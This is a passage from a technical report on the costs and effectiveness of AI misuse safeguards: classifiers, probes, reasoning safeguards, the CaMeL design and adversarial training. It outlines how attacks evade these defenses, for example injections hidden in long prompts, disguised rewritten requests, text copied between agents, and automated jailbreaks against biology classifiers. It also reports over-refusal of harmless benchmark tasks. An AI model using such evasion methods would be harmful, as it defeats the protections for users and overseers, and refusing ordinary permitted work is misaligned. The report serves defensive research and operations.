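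Later results suggest that human contests are a weak test. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the best human submissions against three generations of its production biology classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the human result for all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the contests took weeks or months. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an attack that got at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with little loss of the models' capability.

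Developers can also patch a known weakness with a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026, a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers only this known technique.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

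Other developers also use staged safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI runs a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive one only if it does. Google has deployed probes for Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests them on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks.

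In their cascade, the probe accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is again much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is still about −1, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over windows of ten tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and used the highest result. They trained this probe only on short prompts, but it missed just 3% of the long attacks. Training a different probe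 on long prompts worked about as well overall but took 22 times as much compute.

Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more passages that might score high. One probe that used the highest single-token score flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the probe with windows. Operators should therefore test both attacks and harmless requests at the longest length the service accepts.

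The probes did much worse when another model rewrote the harmful requests to disguise them. The probe with windows missed 42% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Reusing the model after it answers

A newer method reuses more of the guarded model's computation than a probe does. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. They add a short instruction, and the model writes a brief verdict with a priority score for human review. Because the conversation is already in the model's cache, the only extra compute goes to processing the instruction and generating a few output tokens.

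On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be too high for automatic refusals, since it is 20 times the production system's total refusal rate. It may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine further, but an assessment made after the answer can't prevent the user from reading that answer.

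Screening that uses little compute can still produce many false refusals, because the operator has to decide how much harmless material to block. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A classifier also protects only the traffic it screens. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

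## Deciding where to spend a limited compute budget

Thinking and classifiers draw on the same budget, but providers price thinking by the token, while papers report classifier overhead as a percentage. An operator needs to convert both to the same units before choosing between them. The comparison should also include other defenses that use compute, and the service that users lose when a defense obstructs them.

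### One bill for thinking and classifiers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt costs 0.8 cents and a 500-token answer costs 2 cents, so 1,000 such requests cost $28.

The table compares adding 2,000 tokens of thinking with adding a classifier layer at either 1% overhead, roughly Anthropic's latest published figure, or 25%, roughly its first. It also includes fast mode, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. The delays assume that normal mode generates 50 tokens per second and that the classifiers run alongside the model. They exclude the time to read the prompt.

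| Configuration | Cost per 1,000 requests | Added cost | Wait for first visible word | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $28.00 | – | almost none | 10 s |
| Classifiers at 1% | $28.28 | $0.28 | almost none | 10 s |
| Classifiers at 25% | $35.00 | $7.00 | almost none | 10 s |
| 2,000 thinking tokens | $108.00 | $80.00 | 40 s | 50 s |
| 2,000 thinking tokens, fast mode | $216.00 | $188.00 | 16 s | 20 s |

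The first row is only a baseline, since API customers couldn't turn off thinking in the previous version, Fable 5.1. On this request, the 25% layer costs as much as 175 thinking tokens and the 1% layer as much as seven. The gap is smaller for long prompts. With the average Claude.ai prompt of 19,323 tokens, 1,000 requests cost about $175 before any defense, so the 25% layer adds $44, while the thinking still adds $80.

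### How much of the thinking to charge to robustness

The $80 may overstate the price of robustness, because thinking also improves the answer. Accountants call this a joint cost. No measurement can show how much of the $80 paid for robustness, just as none can show how much of a sheep's feed went into its wool rather than its meat. A classifier doesn't improve the answer, so its whole cost counts toward robustness.

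For thinking, the operator can charge only the tokens beyond what the task needs:

$$\text{price of robustness} = p \times \max(0,\; n - n_{\text{task}})$$

Here p is the price of an output token and n is the number of thinking tokens the model uses. The operator would pay for $n_{\text{task}}$ thinking tokens if nobody attacked. The table shows the example under different ways of charging.

| Way of charging | Tokens charged | Cost per 1,000 requests | Compared with classifiers at 25% | Compared with classifiers at 1% |
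|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thinking | 2,000 | $80 | 11 times | 286 times |
| Half of it | 1,000 | $40 | 6 times | 143 times |
| Only the excess, if the task needs 1,500 | 500 | $20 | 3 times | 71 times |
| Only the excess, if the task needs 2,000 | 0 | $0 | free | free |

When deciding whether to raise the effort, it is right to charge security only for the tokens beyond what the task needs, since the operator will pay for the others anyway. If the operator turned thinking on purely for security, the task needs no thinking, so all 2,000 tokens are charged to security. Splitting the bill in half is arbitrary, though it may be useful for reporting.

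To find $n_{\text{task}}$, an operator can run ordinary tasks at each effort setting and choose the lowest one that gives good enough results. The operator can then run attacks at that setting and the higher ones to measure how much the extra tokens improve robustness. The improvement may be small for the money. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would cost another $80 per 1,000 requests, and even in a favorable test, each doubling raised QwQ-32B's robustness by only about 5.5 percentage points.

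Whether thinking is counted as compute for the task or for robustness matters most when comparing products. A coding agent usually has to think at length anyway, and thinking protected Claude models against injections best in coding, so this protection takes little or no extra compute. An agent that copies phone numbers from web pages needs hardly any thinking for the task, so nearly all of its thinking would count as compute for robustness, and in some of Anthropic's browser tests thinking made attacks more successful.

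### Spending more where the stakes are higher

An extra cost of c per request is worth paying if

$$q \, \Delta \, H > c$$

where q is the share of requests that carry an attack, Δ is the reduction in attack success, and H is the loss from one successful attack. For Opus 4.6 on computer use, thinking lowered attack success by 2.2 percentage points and safeguards lowered it by 10. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of either, so suppose they cost the same as in the example, 8 cents for thinking and 0.7 cents for classifiers at 25%. If one request in 10,000 carries an attack, thinking pays for itself only when a successful attack would cost more than about $36,000. For the classifiers, the threshold is $700.

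Few requests put $36,000 at risk, but some do, such as a large payment or a command that deletes a company's database. The amount at risk that justifies the extra thinking falls to about $360 if one request in 100 carries an attack, a rate that is more plausible for an agent that reads email from strangers. Adding the 2,000 tokens only to the riskiest 5% of requests would cut the cost from $80 to $4 per 1,000 requests.

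Operators should base the decision to raise effort on facts their own software can check, such as whether the next action is a payment or whether the text came from outside the company, not on how difficult or suspicious the text looks. They still need a token limit, because an attacker can send material that triggers the higher setting.

*AgentSys* (2026) provides some evidence for checking selectively. In this design, the main agent never reads raw tool results. A short-lived worker agent reads each one and returns only the fields the main agent asked for, such as a name and an email address. Another model must approve any call the worker tries to make to a tool that can change something, such as one that sends a message. If that model rejects the call, a sanitizer removes instruction-like text from the tool result and the worker tries again.

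The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With the selective version, the agent completed 64.4% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. When they dropped the approval step and sanitized every tool result, attack success fell to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 50.9% of the tasks. Against the selective version, an attacker that kept refining its instructions succeeded 2.1% of the time overall, but 6.9% of the time in banking, where mistakes are expensive.

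Checking everything can also use many tokens. *Self-Evolving Defense* reports that putting a guard model around every tool call roughly quadrupled a coding agent's token use. The cost probably rose less, because tokens cost less in a small guard model than in a large agent. The paper's proposed method used fewer tokens than no defense, because the agent refused harmful tasks early. That saving would mostly disappear on ordinary traffic, where few tasks are harmful.

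Operators should therefore measure how defenses affect token use and accuracy on ordinary traffic. *The Price of Safety* (2026) does this for defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious entries in an agent's long-term memory. Four defenses each increased token use by 0% to 3%, and using them together increased it by 4.5%. The paper reports no detectable loss of accuracy, but its margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss is possible.

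### Letting the safeguard reason

A safeguard can also spend compute on its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that read a written policy and a piece of content, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy before deciding. The operator can change the rules just by editing the policy text, whereas an ordinary classifier has to be retrained because it learns the policy indirectly from labeled examples.

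OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with others. In one test, a model had to judge each item under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every judgment was right. The other two tests use F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a model flags with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.

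| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safeguard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look low partly because a model must judge every policy correctly to score. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The safeguard training helped, and the smaller safeguard did nearly as well as the larger one, so model size mattered less than training for the task. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these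 models. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that trained Haiku classifiers beat a larger model that reasoned before each verdict.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10 billion operations per token. Reading the example request's 1,500 tokens and writing 300 tokens of reasoning would take about 18 trillion operations. A guarded model with 70 billion active parameters would use 210 trillion on the same request without reasoning, so the check would add about 9%. This estimate leaves out reading the policy, which an operator can cache. It also counts reading and writing a token equally, although writing usually costs more. At 50 tokens per second, the reasoning would take six seconds.

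In some launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. If all the rest went to serving the product, safety reasoning would have added 19% to the compute used for serving. In subjects such as biology, the company limits this overhead by having the reasoning model review only what its fast first-stage classifiers select. Sometimes the review runs in the background so that users don't wait. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also recommends putting filters that use little compute first.

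An attacker may be able to manipulate the reasoning model, because it has to read text the attacker wrote. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. OpenAI ran this test with the safeguards acting as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could change a safeguard's verdict. Operators should test that before relying on a safeguard.

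Reasoning safeguards seem most useful for new rules, when an operator has few labeled examples, and for the small share of traffic that a first stage flags as suspicious. Once the operator has enough examples, a trained classifier will probably be more accurate and use less compute.

### Separating instructions from data

Thinking and classifiers both rely on recognizing an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that limits what an injected instruction can do even if no model recognizes it. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

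An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a payment to the program. It can still corrupt the information the quarantined model extracts. In the apartment search, a planted instruction might get the model to recommend the attacker's listing, because recommending a listing is already part of the plan.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times the normal input tokens and 2.73 times the normal output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. At those multiples, the cost of the example request would rise from $28 to $77 per 1,000 requests, and the whole increase would be spent on robustness. CaMeL would therefore cost somewhat less than 2,000 tokens of thinking.

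The loss of completed tasks is often more serious. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. When there was no attack, the agent completed 83.0% of tasks without defenses and 74.1% with a sanitizer that cleaned every tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues had reported 53.6% for the CaMeL defense. The sanitizer also stopped all the standard attacks, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak, and 16% of attacks on another benchmark got past it.

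Using results from *AgentSys*, the last column below shows each design's total tokens divided by the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack, compared with the same figure for no defense.

| Design | Total tokens | Tasks completed | Attack success | Relative tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.82 million | 63.5% | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.37 million | 58.5% | 1.3% | 3.1 |
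| Progent | 2.60 million | 63.4% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| AgentSys | 3.25 million | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.9 |
| CaMeL | 6.09 million | 30.0% | 0.0% | 15.7 |

CaMeL looks much worse here than in the GPT-4o results. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model and may have trouble writing the programs that CaMeL needs. A few tasks with very high token use could also raise the total without affecting the median. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes AgentSys, so it may favor that design.

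CaMeL lowers task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing the data, so it couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was needed. CaMeL therefore suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as paying approved invoices, better than open-ended research.

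On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass such text through a separate channel, and none of the attacks then succeeded. This change lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

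But even without CaMeL, the same attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For these models, the benchmark shows a large loss and almost no benefit. The argument for CaMeL is that stronger attacks will come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defenses that rely on a model to tell instructions from data. Past adaptive attacks make that plausible, so a loss of 13 points may be acceptable for an agent that controls a bank account, though it's harder to justify for one that summarizes news.

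CaMeL may come to use fewer tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports internal tests in which reusing stored plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsing code cut token use and delay by up to half. These savings are likely to be largest for repetitive work, where CaMeL already fits best.

### Counting lost service

Defenses also hurt users when they block or weaken answers to harmless requests. The classifiers in Anthropic's production system refuse 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. A 1% compute overhead on 2,000 of the example requests costs 56 cents. If most of those refusals are mistakes, and a lost answer costs the user more than about 56 cents, false refusals cost more than the added compute.

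Anthropic's Fable models often send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that this fallback affected less than 5% of sessions. The share of requests may be quite different, because one session can contain many requests. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says only that the safeguards reroute many queries in these subjects. In most of Anthropic's applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves.

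If a fraction f of requests goes to the weaker model, average quality falls by

$$f \, (Q_{\text{strong}} - Q_{\text{weak}})$$

where the two Q values are the models' scores on the rerouted requests. The average loss can be small even when some users lose a great deal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests of the original Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI gave it an overall score of 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. An operator who only looked at the overall score would miss nearly all of the damage to scientists.

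Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw the fallback on about 8% of tasks, yet Fable 5 came first in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that Opus took over about 15% of tasks. The article gives a refusal rate of about 35%, so the two figures must measure different things. The rerouted tasks may have been harder, in which case the fallback caused only part of the drop.

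Later versions allow a more direct comparison because Anthropic has published scores for Fable and Mythos side by side. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. For version 5.2, the gap was 0.7 points on a science version of that benchmark. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

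The fallback can also weaken another defense. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was against a fallback model, as paddo notes. An operator should either choose a fallback that resists injections well, such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8, or stop the task instead of falling back.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests even when there is no attack. Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it did so because the benchmark looked like a security test. If so, the model would refuse much less often in ordinary use.

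For a very capable model, the quality of the filters can become a problem before the compute they need does. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers trigger more readily than Opus 5's, and Anthropic accepted the extra false refusals, as it had with Fable 5. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The filters' overhead is only about 1%, so Anthropic could run much more filtering, but more compute would help only if it made the filters better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

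### A procedure by type of threat

Before adding any defense, an operator should find the lowest effort setting that does the ordinary task well and measure attack success there. The next step depends on the threat:

1. Users seek dangerous information. Run a probe or small classifier on all traffic and a larger classifier on whatever it flags. Use a reasoning safeguard for new rules and uncertain cases. Don't raise the effort for this purpose, since longer thinking has done little to stop harmful requests. Spend any remaining money on better training data.
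2. Users try to extract secrets from the prompt. Take the secrets out if possible. Otherwise, state a clear rule, hide the reasoning trace, and test whether more thinking helps.
3. Outside text contains planted instructions, and the agent can only answer. Use a sanitizer or classifier on that text. CaMeL is probably not worth its cost here, because it doesn't stop the text from distorting the answer.
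4. Outside text contains planted instructions, and the agent can pay, send or delete. If the steps are known in advance, separate instructions from data as CaMeL does. If they aren't, check each action that changes something and have a person approve the most expensive ones. Raise the effort for those actions only if a test of the same product shows that it lowers attack success.
5. Attackers try to run up the bill. Limit tokens per response, task and user, and use classifiers that return a score without writing out their reasoning.

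## Judging whether the gain is a safety property or a by-product of capability

Longer thinking improves a model's answers to ordinary questions as well as its resistance to attacks. A developer who reports greater resistance from longer thinking may therefore only be describing a general gain in capability rather than a separate safety property. The distinction affects how much credit the developer deserves, and whether robustness needs its own research or will improve anyway as models become more capable.

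### Making the question testable

Robustness is a by-product of capability if it rises whenever general capability rises, whatever caused the rise. It is a safety property if it can change while capability stays fixed. It can also be partly both, as in this simplified formula:

$$R = \alpha C + S$$

R is a model's robustness, C is its general capability, and S is anything that changes robustness without changing capability, such as training on attacks. Robustness would be purely a by-product of capability if S were the same for every model, and purely a safety property if α, the effect of capability on robustness, were zero.

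More capable models should be more robust if α is large, and equally capable models should differ in robustness if S matters. Two further checks are whether thinking helps a model without safety work, and whether attackers gain as much from extra compute as defenders do.

### A capability score from 12 benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word of their title for presenting capability gains as safety progress. To detect it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them $PC_1$, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is the weighted sum of its results:

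$$C_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. The paper then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings match and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. It recoded the safety scores so that higher always means safer. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 81.5% between SAT and ACT math scores, and it treats correlations below 40% as low.

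| Robustness test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: reading questions written to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with typos and altered wording | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP: jailbreaks that a model writes and refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG: jailbreak strings from a gradient-based search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
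| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | – |
| PGD: photographs altered by a gradient-based search | −41.8% | – |

A developer could raise the ANLI score just by training a bigger model. On the jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to be slightly less robust.

The negative correlations are weak, though. If each was calculated from all 26 models, it would have to exceed about 39% in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and only TAP's does. None of the jailbreak correlations with training compute comes close. The data make a strong positive link between capability and jailbreak resistance unlikely, but they don't show that capability made models easier to jailbreak.

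The study has other limits. The jailbreaks were transfer attacks, prepared in advance rather than adapted to each model. Weak models may also have looked robust because they couldn't write a harmful answer good enough to count as a successful attack. And a comparison between models can't separate the effect of capability from that of each developer's safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change, which applies here because their 2024 models predate the reasoning models this report covers.

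### OpenAI's reply

Zaremba and colleagues accept that the charge of safetywashing could apply to them, since longer thinking raises capability. They reply that they don't believe their datasets are inherently correlated with capability, and that Ren and colleagues found similar datasets to be anti-correlated with it. If pretraining raises capability without improving jailbreak resistance, and longer thinking improves both, then longer thinking must contribute something that pretraining doesn't.

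The reply's reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the tests are similar. The tests anti-correlated with capability were jailbreaks, and thinking had mixed results on forbidden requests. Its clearest successes were on arithmetic with a tagged span and web pages with planted instructions, which Ren and colleagues did not test. Following a plainly stated rule while solving a problem could easily improve with general capability. ImageNet-A, which both groups used, counts against the reply because its correlation with capability was 97.9%.

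A more direct check is to keep the model fixed, raise its reasoning effort, and compare the gain in robustness with the gain on the same tasks without an attack. Zaremba and colleagues did this for the Attack-Bard photographs, and the two gains were similar in size. The robustness gain there looks like a by-product of capability, though the test covered only images.

### Does robustness follow capability across models?

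Evidence since 2024 shows only a weak link between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest from late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models with higher scores on graduate-level science questions, but the correlation was only −0.31, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. The agent contest of spring 2025 had found a similarly weak link.

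Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much closer relationship between capability and robustness. They had 22 open models write jailbreaks against 29 targets, using four attack methods and up to 25 tries per request. Targets that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have a lower maximum attack success rate. The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation in that rate once they left out four early Llama models.

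Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite relationship between capability and robustness from Ren and colleagues' earlier study, though they describe the results as consistent. Both studies report negative correlations, but Ren and colleagues correlated capability with the share of attacks that failed, while Panfilov and colleagues used the share that succeeded.

The range of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3, while the contest used mostly leading models, whose scores are closer together, which makes a real trend harder to see. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety-oriented system prompt, which a more capable model may follow better. But the most capable targets were also among the newest, and their developers may have given them more safety training.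 S may therefore have risen along with C, so a strong correlation doesn't show that α is large.

Model size alone is a poor predictor of adversarial robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the attack.

### Models of similar capability

In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compared the company's models with those of other developers on Gray Swan's newer benchmark of planted instructions, all with thinking on. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

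| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, had a rate of 16.5%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5 did.

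Anthropic published a comparison in which its own models did best, so the test conditions matter. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have made the other models look more robust, so they can't explain Claude's lead. A more serious concern is that the benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. A developer that had trained against similar attacks would do well on the benchmark and might do worse against new ones. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures, so it is not an independent check.

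The benchmark has 28 scenarios, so the gap between Opus 5 and Sol equals about five scenarios, while the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 equals less than a fifth of one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters but differ by 0.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The differences in the table are therefore too small to rank the three most robust Claude models.

Capability alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies. Sol is the most capable GPT-5.6 model. Opus 4.8 is from an earlier generation than Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper line, yet attackers succeeded against each less than a third as often as against Sol. Capability alone could explain this only if both models were far more capable than Sol.

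Within OpenAI's family, the most capable GPT-5.6 variant is also the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 4.5, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Models from one developer share much of their safety training, so S varies less among them and the effect of capability is easier to see. But a developer may also put more safety work into its largest model. The pattern also isn't reliable. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the new Claude models, at 0.93%, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5.

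Other comparisons suggest that S matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the science questions, but attackers in the late-2025 contest succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their curve were much more robust than their capability predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models were more capable but lost this advantage.

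The most controlled evidence comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who prepared their attackers by briefly retraining the 22 open models to stop refusing harmful requests while preserving their general abilities. If retraining can remove a model's refusals and leave its capability largely intact, refusal is a safety property by the definition above. This doesn't show whether the extra robustness from thinking is also a safety property.

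### Safety work that has to come first

Thinking might do little by itself and still make earlier safety work more effective. The formula can allow for this with a term in which capability and safety work multiply:

$$R = \alpha C + S + \beta C S$$

If thinking raises capability by ΔC, robustness rises by (α + βS)ΔC, where S is the amount of safety work the model has already had. If α is small and β is large, thinking would do little for the robustness of models that had had no safety work.

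Much of the evidence fits that description. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions, and three of them, including the existence of a clear rule, have to be met before thinking can help. McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning helped on altered images mainly after robustness training. Even the o1 models, which had no adversarial training for the tasks in the experiments, had already learned OpenAI's safety rules.

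Newer models have had much more of this preparation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an attacking model. The attacker may change one tool result or a few files in a defending agent's task, and it can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds. Training the attacker took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

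Sol was nevertheless almost no more robust than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark in Anthropic's comparison. The training may not have carried over well to those attacks. GPT-5.5 may also have already had some of the same benefit, since OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker on every production model since GPT-5.2. More training doesn't always make thinking more useful, either. GPT-5.6-Terra gained little from higher effort, perhaps because training had already produced most of the available gain.

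A developer could measure β directly by attacking two versions of one model, with and without safety training, at low and high reasoning effort. As an invented example, suppose more thinking raises robustness from 20% to 25% without safety training and from 60% to 80% with it. Of the 20-point gain in the safety-trained version, 5 points would have come without the safety training and 15 depend on it. Developers already make versions of their models with reduced safety training for internal tests, so they should be able to run this experiment.

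The question is simpler for classifiers, because their protection comes from written rules and training examples. Without these, there would be no classifier to run.

### When the attacker can think too

A defense that improves only because models in general improve has another weakness, which is that attackers use models as well. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacking model's average success rose almost in a straight line with its capability. They then predicted success from the gap between attacker and target. If a and t are the two models' MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, their median curve is

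$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The table applies the curve to example scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
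| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% |

Attack success falls from 31% to 9% when only the target improves, but returns to 31% when the attacker improves by the same amount. The improved attacker succeeds 68% of the time against the old target. On this curve, a general rise in capability protects a model only against attackers who don't improve too. Humans are the main example, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them.

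The curve is only a rough guide because it measures capability with a single benchmark, compares different models rather than different amounts of thinking time, and leaves out models trained specifically as attackers. That last omission can matter a lot. GPT-Red, which was trained this way, found more successful attacks than the human participants in scenarios from the 2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It also beat GPT-5.5 when both could query the target equally often.

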